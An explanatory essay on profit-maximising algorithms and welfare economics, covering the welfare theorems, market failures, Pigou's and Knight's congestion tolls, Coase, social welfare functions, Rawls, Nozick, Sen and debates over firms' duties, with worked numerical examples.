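# Profit-maximising algorithms and how they depart from fairness and well-being

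## When the pursuit of profit serves everyone, and when it does not

A profit-maximising algorithm is a computer program that chooses a firm's actions to make the firm's profit, or some measurable stand-in for profit, as large as possible. Hotels and airlines use such programs to set prices, lenders to decide on loans, social media companies to order posts, and ride-hailing companies to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. They range from a few lines of arithmetic to large neural networks, but all have four parts: an objective, data, a set of permitted actions, and a search for the best of those actions.

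A hotel might use a program to set the nightly price of a room. The program's objective, the quantity it maximises, is expected profit, which is the price minus the cost of serving a guest, times the number of rooms the hotel can expect to sell. Its data are records of past prices and bookings, and its permitted actions might be all whole-dollar prices between $80 and $300. It searches by estimating sales at each price, picking the price with the highest expected profit, and occasionally trying another price to improve the estimates. In symbols, the program picks the action *a* from the permitted set *A* that maximises E[profit | *a*, data], the expected profit from *a* given the data.

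The guests' enjoyment, the neighbours' sleep and the cleaners' wages affect this calculation only to the extent that they change the hotel's revenue or costs. Many firms cannot measure profit quickly enough, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want, which creates other problems. The question of whether such a narrow calculation can still serve all these people is much older than computers. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people who freely pursue their own interests will, under competition, also serve the public's interest. Economists spent the next two centuries working out when that is true.

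### Surplus and efficiency

Suppose a passenger would pay up to $20 for a ride, and the ride costs the driver $12 in fuel, wear and time. The trade creates $8 of value, which economists call the surplus. Any fare between $12 and $20 leaves the surplus at $8 and only changes how the two divide it. At a fare of $15, the passenger keeps $5, the consumer surplus, and the driver keeps $3, the profit. At a fare of $19, the passenger keeps $1 and the driver keeps $7.

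An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. If the passenger and the driver fail to meet, the outcome is inefficient, because a ride at any fare between $12 and $20 would help both. If they meet, the outcome is efficient whether the fare is $13 or $19. Efficiency means only that nothing is wasted, not that the distribution is just, so an economy in which one person owns almost everything can be efficient.

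### The first welfare theorem

The modern form of Smith's claim is the first welfare theorem. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, set it out for a committee of the United States Congress. In a competitive equilibrium, households choose the goods they like best among those they can afford at the going prices, firms choose the production plan that earns the most profit at the same prices, and the quantities match. The theorem is that every such equilibrium is efficient, provided that certain conditions hold:

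- Price-taking. Every buyer and seller treats prices as given, because none is large enough to move them.
- Complete markets. Everything that matters to anybody has a price and a market, including goods for delivery at later dates.
- Good information. All parties know the prices and know what they are trading.
- No externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and that the decider does not pay or receive.

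The proof depends on firms maximising profit. Suppose some other feasible outcome made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, what that person would get must cost more than what they bought, or they would have bought it already. By the same reasoning, and on the mild assumption that people always have a use for a little more of something, what everyone else would get must cost at least as much as what they bought. The new outcome would therefore be worth more in total at market prices than the old one. But each firm has already chosen the production plan worth the most at those prices, net of what it uses up, so the economy cannot produce anything worth more, and no such improvement is feasible.

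This argument does not depend on a firm's motives, or on whether a person or a program picks the plan. If anything, a good program reduces waste where the theorem's other conditions hold, because the theorem assumes that firms find the most profitable plan, and human managers often miss it.

Arrow also showed that if the conditions hold and there are no large economies of scale, a society can reach any efficient outcome through markets by first reallocating what people own. Complaints about the market are then complaints about the distribution of income. Arrow noted, following Pareto, that this is no reason to accept what a market produces when the starting distribution is unacceptable.

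### What goes wrong when a condition fails

A market failure is a condition under which self-interested trade leads to an inefficient outcome. The term comes from Francis Bator, an MIT economist, whose paper *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (1958) classified the ways in which prices can fail to produce the efficient outcome the theorem describes. The types are easiest to see by removing the theorem's conditions one at a time.

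The first case is a seller that does not have to take the market price as given. Suppose four buyers value an item at $10, $8, $5 and $4, and each unit costs $2 to make. Competition pushes the price down to $2, all four buy, and the surplus is $19. A single seller that must charge everyone the same price would earn a profit of $8 at a price of $10, $12 at $8, $9 at $5 and $8 at $4. It therefore charges $8. Two buyers go without an item that they value above its cost, and $5 of surplus is lost. The seller has market power, the ability to hold a price above the competitive level without losing all trade. An employer that can hold wages below the competitive level has it too. The seller looks for the most profitable action just as a price-taking firm does, but its actions now affect the price.

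Economies of scale tend to produce market power. When an extra unit costs less to make than the average unit, as with software, a firm that charged only the cost of the extra unit would lose money. Arrow showed that a competitive equilibrium cannot exist if economies of scale are large relative to the whole economy.

Trade can collapse altogether when one side knows more than the other. Arrow's example is life insurance sold to two kinds of people with different life expectancies, whom the insurer cannot tell apart. George Akerlof made a similar problem famous in 1970 with the market for used cars. Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of $8,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $8,000 will sell. Those cars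 are worth $4,000 on average to their owners and $6,000 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $8,000. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

The condition that markets be complete fails less visibly. Arrow pointed out that most future transactions have no present market, so the condition, taken strictly, is false. Some markets cannot exist because people lack the necessary information. Two parties cannot make a contract that depends on an event if one of them will never know whether it happened. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that when information is imperfect or markets are missing, competitive outcomes are generally inefficient, even by a standard that allows for those gaps, and that well-chosen taxes and subsidies could in principle leave everyone better off. Taken literally, this means that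 markets fail nearly everywhere, but it does not establish how large the failures are or whether any real government could find the right taxes.

The phrase "the goods they like best" also assumes that people choose well. The theorem ranks outcomes by people's choices, so it applies to their well-being only if those choices are good for them. An internality is a harm that people do to their own later selves, rather than to others, through error or weak self-control, such as the fees for a subscription that someone means to cancel and never does. A program that learns from sales records cannot tell such mistakes from good choices, because a purchase that the buyer regrets adds as much to revenue as one the buyer is glad of.

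Bator's list of failures also includes the case where prices may lead a profit-seeking firm to a local maximum, a plan better than all nearby plans but far worse than some distant one. A program that adjusts a price by a few cents at a time and keeps whatever raises profit will stop at the first local maximum it reaches.

### Pigou's two roads

Externalities are the failure with the longest literature, and the standard example is about traffic. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described it in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, using horse carts on two roads between the same two towns. Transport researchers now use a version with simple numbers.

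Each morning 1,000 drivers travel from A to D on either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road is more direct but gets congested, so its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The trip takes 18 minutes if 300 drivers use the narrow road and 60 minutes if all 1,000 do.

If drivers choose for themselves, all 1,000 take the narrow road, because it never takes more than 60 minutes and takes less if even one of them goes the other way. So everyone spends 60 minutes, the same as if the narrow road did not exist.

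A planner could shorten the average trip by splitting the drivers evenly between the two roads. If *x* is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average trip is *x* × 60*x* + (1 − *x*) × 60, or 60(*x*² − *x* + 1) minutes, which is smallest at *x* = ½. With 500 drivers on each road, the trip takes 30 minutes on the narrow road and still takes 60 on the wide one, so the average is 45. The drivers as a group save 15,000 minutes each morning, and nobody travels longer than before.

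Drivers do not reach this split by themselves, because each additional driver on the narrow road delays every other driver there by 0.06 minutes. That is under four seconds, too little for any of them to notice, but with 500 drivers on the road it adds up to 30 minutes. The driver who causes the delay bears none of it. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time charges each driver for the delay they cause. Taking the narrow road then means 30 minutes of driving plus a toll worth another 30, which makes it equivalent to taking the wide road, and the traffic settles at half and half.

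Here the ratio of the uncoordinated, selfish outcome to the best one is 60 to 45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this is the worst ratio possible on any road network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces this result back to Pigou's two roads. The bound depends heavily on the straight-line relationship. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the worst ratio is about 1.63 when times rise with the square of traffic and about 1.90 when they rise with the cube, and it has no upper limit when times approach infinity as traffic nears a road's capacity.

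### Knight's reply, and who gets the gain

In *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924), Frank Knight, one of the founders of the Chicago school of economics, argued that the tax Pigou's example seemed to call for was unnecessary. If somebody owned the narrow road, he argued, the owner would set the toll at the right level out of greed.

In the example above, the owner can charge at most the value of the time that the narrow road saves, since any driver can take the wide road in 60 minutes. For a share *x* of drivers to use the narrow road, the toll must be 60 − 60*x*. Revenue per driver in the whole population is then *x*(60 − 60*x*), which is largest at *x* = ½, where the toll is 30, exactly equal to Pigou's tax. The table gives the results for four tolls, with money converted into minutes of drivers' time.

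| Toll | Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Time plus toll, each driver | Total driving time | Toll revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 750 | 45 | 60 | 48,750 | 11,250 |
| 30 | 500 | 30 | 60 | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| 45 | 250 | 15 | 60 | 48,750 | 11,250 |

Driving time and revenue add up to 60,000 in every row, so an owner who maximises revenue also minimises driving time, without intending to. Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, explain Knight's result in the same way: the toll leaves the drivers' burden unchanged, so any gain to the owner is a gain for the group as a whole.

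But the fourth column does not change. A driver on the wide road spends 60 minutes, and a driver on the narrow road spends 30 minutes and pays a toll worth another 30. No driver is better off than in the original jam. The outcome is efficient, but the entire gain of 15,000 minutes goes to whoever collects the toll.

A government that collects the same toll can return the money to drivers, which a private owner has no reason to do. If it shares the revenue equally among all 1,000 drivers, whichever road they take, each gets the equivalent of 15 minutes, and everyone's cost falls from 60 minutes to 45. If the money went back only to those who paid it, the toll would no longer discourage anyone.

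Profit-seeking does have one advantage in this setting, which is that the owner needs no traffic forecast or measurement of delay. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that Pigou's toll depends on knowing how many people will drive. An official who expects 250 drivers would set the toll at 15. If 1,000 turn up, 750 of them take the narrow road, and the total driving time is 48,750 minutes instead of 45,000. An owner charging 15 would collect 11,250, but could discover by trying a higher price that 15,000 was possible. A pricing program could find the right toll from its sales records alone.

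All of this, though, depends on some drivers using the wide road. Suppose that only 250 people drive. Without a toll they all take the narrow road and arrive in 15 minutes, which is the best possible arrangement. A private owner would charge each of them the equivalent of 45 minutes, the most they will pay before they switch. The outcome is still efficient, since they all stay on the narrow road, but no one saves any time and each driver's combined time and toll rises from 15 minutes to 60. Pigou's tax would also leave them worse off, by 15 minutes each. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) notes that on Pigou's roads in light traffic such a toll doubles the burden on drivers. It also cites a general proof that where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, tolls of this kind never lower the users' total burden once the toll itself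 is counted. Whether users gain from an efficient toll depends on where the money goes.

Knight's conclusion fails outright when there is no uncongested road. Salant and Seegert consider two roads that both clog, each with its own profit-seeking owner. To attract one more driver, an owner has to lure that driver away from the rival road, which then becomes emptier and more attractive. Toll cuts therefore attract few drivers, and both owners charge more than Pigou's toll. For example, suppose a trip on one road takes 60 minutes times that road's share of the traffic, and a trip on the other takes 30 minutes plus 60 minutes times its own share. With no tolls, everyone travels for 45 minutes. The efficient tolls, measured in equivalent minutes of travel time, are 37.5 and 22.5, and they reduce the average trip to about 43.1 minutes. By Salant and Seegert's formulas, the private owners charge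 70 and 50. The average trip is then about 43.3 minutes, close to the efficient result, but each driver's combined time and toll rises from 45 to 105.

So the two owners waste very little but take a great deal, at least if everyone has to travel. *What Private Tolling Gets Wrong for America's Roads*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, concludes from this research that if private firms set tolls, the government should run an alternative, such as a train on the same route. With a free train that took an hour, no driver in the example would bear more than 60.

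McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou meant his example of the two roads to prove that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much, not to illustrate an externality. That claim is false, and Pigou dropped the example from his book after Knight attacked it. It reappeared only in 1954, when the transport economist Alan Walters used it to argue for road charges and suggested a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a similar charge in 2003.

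### Taxes or bargains

In later editions of *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou made a general argument that does not depend on the roads example. He distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from the social net product, which includes what goes to anyone. Self-interest maximises only the private net product. The two differ when a business, in serving its customers, benefits others it cannot charge or harms others it cannot be made to compensate. A lighthouse helps ships that pay no toll. Factory smoke dirties washing, damages buildings and forces people to light their lamps early; Pigou's first edition repeated an estimate that smoke left London with 12 per cent of the sunlight it should have had. The buyer and seller cannot repair the harm by rewriting their contract, because the victim is not a party to it. The state can, by taxing activities that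 cause such harm and subsidising those that provide unpaid benefits.

Such a tax is convenient for a firm that runs a profit-maximising algorithm, because it changes only the cost figure in the objective and leaves the program and its search as they are. Finding the right figure is difficult.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory from hurting its neighbours hurts the factory, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, adding a third steer means paying $3 more in damages. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the removal of the third steer, and a cattle-raiser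 who keeps it gives up that $3. Either way, the third steer costs its owner $3, and the owner keeps it only if the meat is worth more than that plus the other costs.

Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple rule of compensation would not. Suppose the farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and the cattle destroy $3 worth of it. A cattle-raiser who has to pay for the damage would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted. The farmer would earn only $2 from planting, and so would accept anything above that. They agree to leave the field unplanted, which is the better outcome because the $2 gain from planting is less than the $3 of damage.

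Later economists named the general result the Coase theorem: if people can bargain without cost and the law makes clear who holds which rights, the outcome is efficient whoever holds them. Who holds the rights still determines who pays whom. In the Dallas Fed's version, with a railway and a farmer, the total gain is $190 whichever of them holds the right, and only its division changes.

Coase recognised that bargaining has costs. To make a deal, people must find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. These transaction costs are small for a farmer and a single neighbour but prohibitive on the two roads. Some 500 drivers would have to agree each morning to take the slow road in return for payments from the other 500, and each driver in the paying group would do best to let the rest pay. Knight's owner avoids this problem by replacing negotiation among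 a thousand drivers with one posted price, but keeps the proceeds.

When transaction costs are high, Coase argued, the law's assignment of rights does affect efficiency, because people cannot correct a bad assignment by trading. Government regulation may then improve matters, and Coase thought this most likely where many people are involved, as with smoke. But regulation has costs too, sometimes very large ones, and the best course may be to do nothing. Most disputes over profit-maximising algorithms resemble the smoke case more than the cattle case, because one firm deals with millions of people who each lose a little, and few of them would find it worthwhile to negotiate.

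### Governments fail too

Harold Demsetz, an economist at UCLA, took the point about government further than Coase had. In a 1969 passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter in a book on the UCLA school of economics, Demsetz objected to judging real markets against an ideal that no institution could reach. He argued that real arrangements should be compared with each other, and that people who ignore this tend to believe that the alternative is always better, that something can be had for nothing, and that people could be different from what they are.

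Demsetz (2011), in *The Problem of Social Cost: What Problem?*, returned to Pigou's roads and agreed with Knight that open roads without prices are a failure of public management, since whoever runs them has neglected to charge for them. Demsetz also denied that transaction costs make a market inefficient. If shipping a good costs more than the buyer would gain from it, nobody calls the failure to ship it a waste, and the same reasoning applies to a bargain that would cost more to arrange than it would yield. This is right as far as it goes, but if every deal that fails to happen was by definition not worth its cost, almost any state of affairs counts as efficient, and the concept no longer helps anyone choose between two laws. Coase's observation that people may produce more under one assignment of rights than under another still holds, and somebody has to choose the assignment.

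Pigou anticipated the problem of imperfect government. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he argued that market failure creates only a prima facie case for public intervention, because authorities are "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". He proposed designing better authorities, with expert commissions whose members serve long terms and do not depend on the next election.

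James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubted that even honest and well-informed voters would choose the right tax. In *Market Failure and Political Failure* (1988), he imagines a polluting industry and three equally large groups: people who buy its product, people who suffer from its pollution, and people affected by neither. They choose by majority vote between no tax, the efficient tax, the tax that raises the most revenue, and a tax high enough to shut the industry down. The winning coalition shares the proceeds. Buyers want the lowest tax and sufferers the highest, while the unaffected group wants money and so favours the revenue-maximising tax. The efficient tax loses in every case he considers. When the groups are equal, the unaffected group gets its preferred tax, with the sufferers' support if that tax is higher than the efficient one and the buyers' support if it is lower.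 If one group is large enough to win alone, the result is no tax, a shutdown or the revenue-maximising tax, depending on the group.

The model is deliberately simple, with voters who care only about their own money. Buchanan concedes that when the revenue-maximising tax is lower than the efficient one, the vote still moves production in the right direction. The important quantity is the gap between those two taxes. On Pigou's roads with 1,000 drivers there is no gap, because a toll of 30 both raises the most money and saves the most time. A majority seeking revenue would choose that toll for the same reason as Knight's owner, and the 15,000 minutes would go to the majority instead of the owner.

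## Fairness and well-being: what efficiency leaves out

On Pigou's two roads, the right toll is efficient no matter who keeps the money. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made the general point in 1970 that an economy can be efficient while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) calls efficiency and growth the most important consequence-based argument for markets but notes, citing Sen, that this argument leaves open how a society shares its income. Fairness in this sense concerns who ends up with what. Lenders and courts also use the word to mean equal treatment by a decision rule, which has its own statistical definitions.

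Efficiency gives little guidance even on everyday decisions, because most of them hurt somebody. Suppose a storm leaves a hotel with one free room and two people who want it. An executive would pay $300 to avoid a dull drive home. A student has $90, would spend all of it on the room, and will otherwise sleep in a car. The hotel's pricing program sells the room to the executive. Giving the room to the student instead would make the executive worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

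In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that gives an answer in more cases. It approves a change if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. If the student would give up the room for $150, giving it to the executive passes the test, because the executive values it at $300. But if the executive actually pays the $150, both of them gain, and the change already meets the Pareto criterion. If the executive does not pay, the student sleeps in the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes this objection and adds that such tests favour the rich, who can offer a lot for what they want. Economists who study particular industries still add up willingness to pay in much the same way, and a program that maximises revenue does something similar for a different purpose.

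### Markets first, transfers afterwards

One answer is to leave the hotel's program alone and give the student more money. This rests on the second welfare theorem, the usual name for Arrow's result about reaching any efficient outcome by first reallocating what people own. Under the theorem's conditions, the efficient outcome that seems fairest has a set of prices at which no firm would change its production plan and no household would trade away its share. If wealth is reallocated so that each household can afford its share at those prices, ordinary trading leads to that outcome.

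The theorem suggests a division of labour in which firms and their software maximise profit and governments handle justice through taxes and transfers. There is also a practical case for this division. A cap on room rates during storms would help whoever books first, rich or poor, and would give hotels less reason to open spare rooms. Transfers go to people because they are poor, and they leave prices free to reflect scarcity.

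But the theorem needs transfers that do not depend on anything people can change, and a government rarely has the information to make them. Suppose Ann could earn $100,000 a year and Bob $20,000, and the government wants each to end up with $60,000. It can see only what people earn, not what they could earn, so it takes $40,000 from anyone who earns $100,000 and gives $40,000 to anyone who earns $20,000. Ann can now work a fifth as much, earn $20,000, collect the transfer and still have $60,000. If she does, there is no tax revenue to pay for anybody's transfer. James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income tax around this problem in 1971. A government has to redistribute less than it would like or accept that people will work less.

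The political will to redistribute is also scarce. The theorem shows that a fair distribution is compatible with markets, but the people who gain most from the market have the means and motive to resist the transfers. If the legislature never passes them, the student gains nothing. Jonny Anomaly and Geoffrey Brennan, like Demsetz, ask critics of a market's distribution to show that real politics would do better. Anyone who defends a firm's conduct by pointing to transfers that somebody else will make must likewise show that real politics would deliver them.

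### Ranking whole distributions

Judging which of two distributions is better requires a rule when some people gain and others lose. A social welfare function provides one by combining each person's well-being, or utility, into a single number for the group. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 100 and 4, and another gives them 60 and 9. The sum of utilities, which utilitarians use, is 104 under the first policy and 69 under the second, so it favours the first. The sum of the natural logarithms favours the second, by 6.29 to 5.99, and so does the minimum utility, by 9 to 4.

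These rules belong to one family. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, a paper on sharing out a scarce resource as claims arrive one by one, write it with a single parameter α:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the average utility, which ranks outcomes for a fixed population as the sum does. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so we use its limit, the *n*th root of the product of all the utilities, which ranks outcomes as the sum of their logarithms does. As α grows without limit, only the lowest utility counts. In each case, the result is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual outcome.

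| α | Rule | Utilities (100, 4) | Utilities (60, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 52 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | In between | 36 | 28.9 |
| 1 | Product, or sum of logarithms | 20 | 23.2 |
| 2 | In between | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| No limit | Minimum | 4 | 9 |

The preference switches at an α of about 0.82. α sets the weight on a small gain, which is proportional to 1/*u*^α for a person at utility *u*. At α = 0, everyone's gains count equally. At α = 1, a gain to the person at utility 4 counts 25 times as much as the same gain to the person at utility 100, and at α = 2 it counts 625 times as much.

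In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi argued for judging a society by its average utility. He considered an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. An observer who maximises expected utility would prefer the society with the highest average. The argument's weak point is its assumption about the observer's attitude to risk, since a very cautious observer would judge societies mostly by their worst position.

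The numbers are also open to dispute, because nobody can measure utility directly. Suppose a different method of measurement multiplies the second person's figures by ten, so that the choice is between (100, 40) and (60, 90). The second policy now has the higher sum, 150 to 140. It already had the higher product and still does, because multiplying one person's utility by a constant scales both policies' products equally. John Nash relied on this property in 1950 when he proposed solving a bargaining problem by maximising the product of two parties' gains.

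Maximising the sum of utilities does not have to be hard on the poor either. Suppose the figures in the example were incomes in thousands of dollars, and each doubling of income added the same amount of utility. A utilitarian would then add up the logarithms of income and choose (60, 9). How much a utilitarian would redistribute depends on how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which is an empirical question.

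The choice of α also affects how good a result a program can guarantee. Dütting and colleagues compare a program that must commit resources as claims arrive with an imaginary prophet who sees all the claims in advance. When fairness means that people do well on average over many runs, a program that knows the probabilities of future claims can guarantee half of the prophet's result at any α. A program that has to learn from a finite sample of past data can guarantee a fixed fraction for α up to 1. Above 1, it can guarantee only 1/*n* of the prophet's result for *n* people, no more than it would get by splitting the resource equally. This is because the result then depends on finding the one person who needs most of the resource, and a finite sample may not reveal who that is.

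A different approach avoids comparing utilities. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's bundle of goods. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, everyone could have bought any bundle that anyone else bought, so nobody envies anybody. By the first welfare theorem, the result can also be efficient. Economists regard this as one of the best arguments that a market can be fair, but it requires equal budgets, which no actual society has, and the same prices for everybody.

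### Rawls and Nozick

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked what principles people would choose for their society from an impartial position, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, talents and aims. Unlike Harsanyi, he did not assume that they had an equal chance of being anyone in that society. He argued that they would protect basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, and would then adopt the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

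Economists usually represent the difference principle with the minimum function, which is slightly wrong. The principle applies to what Rawls called primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims, and not to utilities. It also applies to a society's basic institutions, not to each transaction. A Rawlsian would not object to the $300 hotel room in itself, but would ask whether a system that lets hotels charge what they like, together with its taxes and public services, leaves the poorest people better off than any alternative would.

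Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no such pattern can be the test of justice. If people acquire things justly and transfer them voluntarily, whatever distribution results is just. His example begins with any distribution you consider fair. A million fans then each choose to pay 25 cents extra to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain play, which leaves him with $250,000 more than before. To keep the original pattern, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick considered taxes on earnings "morally on par with forced labor", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

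The objection that taxation takes what belongs to somebody assumes that property rights exist before any state. If law creates those rights, the tax code is one of the rules that determine who owns what, and the objection loses its force. Nozick's theory also requires redress for past injustice, and much of the world's land changed hands by conquest. In 1985 Sen argued that defenders of absolute property rights must either accept that a just process may leave some people to starve or admit that consequences matter, which makes the case for markets conditional. Few defenders of markets respond by appealing to merit. Frank Knight, who defended the private road owner against Pigou, and Friedrich Hayek both denied that market incomes reflect moral desert.

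Even on Nozick's terms, a firm can wrong its customers through its software. On his process view, a sale obtained by fraud is not a just transfer, so a customer has a strong complaint about a hidden fee, though not about a high price.

### What people choose and what is good for them

Every social welfare function takes as input a measure of each person's well-being, but a company's records contain only what people bought or clicked on. Whether purchases and clicks can serve as a proxy for well-being depends on what well-being is. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

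Economists mostly work with a version of the desire theory, in which people are better off when they get what they prefer, and choices reveal preferences. Its advantages are that choices are observable and that most people know more about their own lives than an economist does. But people also choose by mistake, such as when they keep a subscription they mean to cancel. The usual fix is to count only the preferences people would have if they were informed and had thought about it. This is a more plausible account of well-being, but it means that a purchase no longer proves the buyer gained.

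Sen's deeper objection was that people who have long lived with deprivation often limit their desires to what seems possible. A landless labourer or a wife with no say in her household may report being content, and someone who measured welfare by satisfied desires would find little wrong. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Sellers can shape preferences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on markets describes how the economist David George coined the phrase "preference pollution" for what happens when markets steer people towards wants that are profitable to satisfy but that they would not choose to have on reflection.

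Sen's alternative was to look at capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be. A bicycle gives mobility only to somebody who can ride it, so people with equal goods may have unequal capabilities. A wheelchair user may need much more money than a neighbour to get around equally well. Capabilities also differ from outcomes. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat more.

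All this can be criticised as paternalistic. If purchases do not prove that buyers benefit, somebody else has to judge what is good for them, and that person may be ignorant, self-interested or have different tastes. Sen's emphasis on options partly addresses this criticism, because a society can ensure that everyone is able to eat well and still let people fast. But it does not settle which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public debate.

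The charge is strongest against rules that forbid a choice, and much weaker against a rule that cancelling a subscription must be as easy as starting one. Such a rule helps forgetful subscribers without burdening contented ones. Without it, the company still influences customers' choices through the design of its cancellation page, possibly using a program that tested which version lost the fewest subscribers.

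### What a firm owes

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an article for *The New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that firms should not try to correct these problems even if the state does not. He saw an executive as an employee of the shareholders, who generally want to make as much money as possible. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, or cuts pollution by more than the law and the company's own interest require, is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise, and workers if wages drop. Friedman argued that this amounts to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it without being elected. He also doubted that it would work, because running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation, and shareholders can replace an executive who spends their money this way. He added that people who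 want to do good can use their own money.

Friedman wrote that executives should make money while respecting the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", a condition that both his admirers and his critics often leave out. He ends the article by requiring "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Read literally, that rules out price-fixing and misleading customers even where no court would punish them. Friedman never spelled out what ethical custom includes. A human manager learns it by living in a society, but a pricing program is constrained only by the limits someone writes into its permitted actions or its objective, so whoever sets up the program has to decide what ethical custom requires.

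The philosopher Joseph Heath derives a stricter set of rules from the case for markets itself. In *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), Heath restates the idea that society lets firms pursue profit because competition among them tends to produce efficient outcomes. Firms may therefore not make money in ways that defeat this purpose. The rules rest on efficiency, not on rights or fairness, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Heath's earlier essays explains. Under these rules, managers must keep harm to outsiders low and reduce customers' ignorance instead of profiting from it. They must not keep rivals out or fight regulation that corrects a market failure. They must also treat prices as given, which would forbid the single seller with four buyers from charging $8 instead of $2.

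That makes Heath's view far more demanding than it sounds, since many programs are built solely to set the most profitable price. In practice, a firm that gives up such profits alone may lose out to rivals that do not. Heath accepts this as an excuse at best, and only for firms that support rules binding everyone. The view also has a theoretical difficulty, because fixing one market failure can make matters worse when others remain. A monopolist that pollutes also produces less than competing firms would, so breaking up the monopoly may increase the pollution. Heath's rules are therefore useful generalisations rather than theorems.

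The philosopher Abraham Singer raised a different objection in *Justice Failure* (2018). Heath leaves equality to the welfare state, so that firms need only worry about efficiency. Singer argues that where the state fails to provide a just distribution, the reason for excusing firms from justice disappears. Managers then have duties not to dodge taxes or buy political influence, and to help correct unequal opportunity. Heath's side can accept many of these duties, because a company that stops lobbying for special favours, for example, does not become less efficient. The dispute is over duties that cost firms money, such as selling below the market price to poor customers. This would make firms less efficient and help only the poor people who buy from them, though in a country with no functioning welfare state it might be the only help available.

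Both views place duties on managers. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, start instead from Friedman's premise that managers should do what shareholders want. They question whether shareholders want only money, since many buy electric cars or free-range chicken at some cost to themselves. If someone would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage, why would they not want their company to do the same?

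Friedman would reply that the company should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good can be separated, as with gifts to charity, but often they can't be. If a shop sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings, shareholders who spend the profits on gun control may achieve less than the shop would by not selling the magazines.

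In one of their examples, a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or earn $100 cleanly. After subtracting the damage, the dirty method is worth $90 to society and the clean one $100. A shareholder who gives other people's losses a weight λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean method if 100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6. Even someone who cares half as much about strangers' losses as about their own would vote for the dirty method.

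Even shareholders who favour the clean method may not be able to keep it. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 but would be worth $150 if it switched to the dirty method. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will get only their portion of $110. Each small shareholder does better by selling, because selling pays more if the bid succeeds, and the seller can buy back in at $100 if it fails. No single shareholder's decision is likely to change the result, so few feel responsible for it. The bidder takes over, switches to the dirty method and makes $30. A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay at least $150 for something worth $100 once clean, and so would lose at least $50. Hart and Zingales call this tendency towards the dirty method "amoral drift". American law now makes such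 two-price bids difficult, but they think the drift persists because many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise share value.

Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Managers, and whoever writes the objective of the company's software, would then know how much profit the owners are willing to give up. But only shareholders can vote, and their votes are proportional to their shares. Rich people own most of the shares, and the people downwind of the factory may own none.

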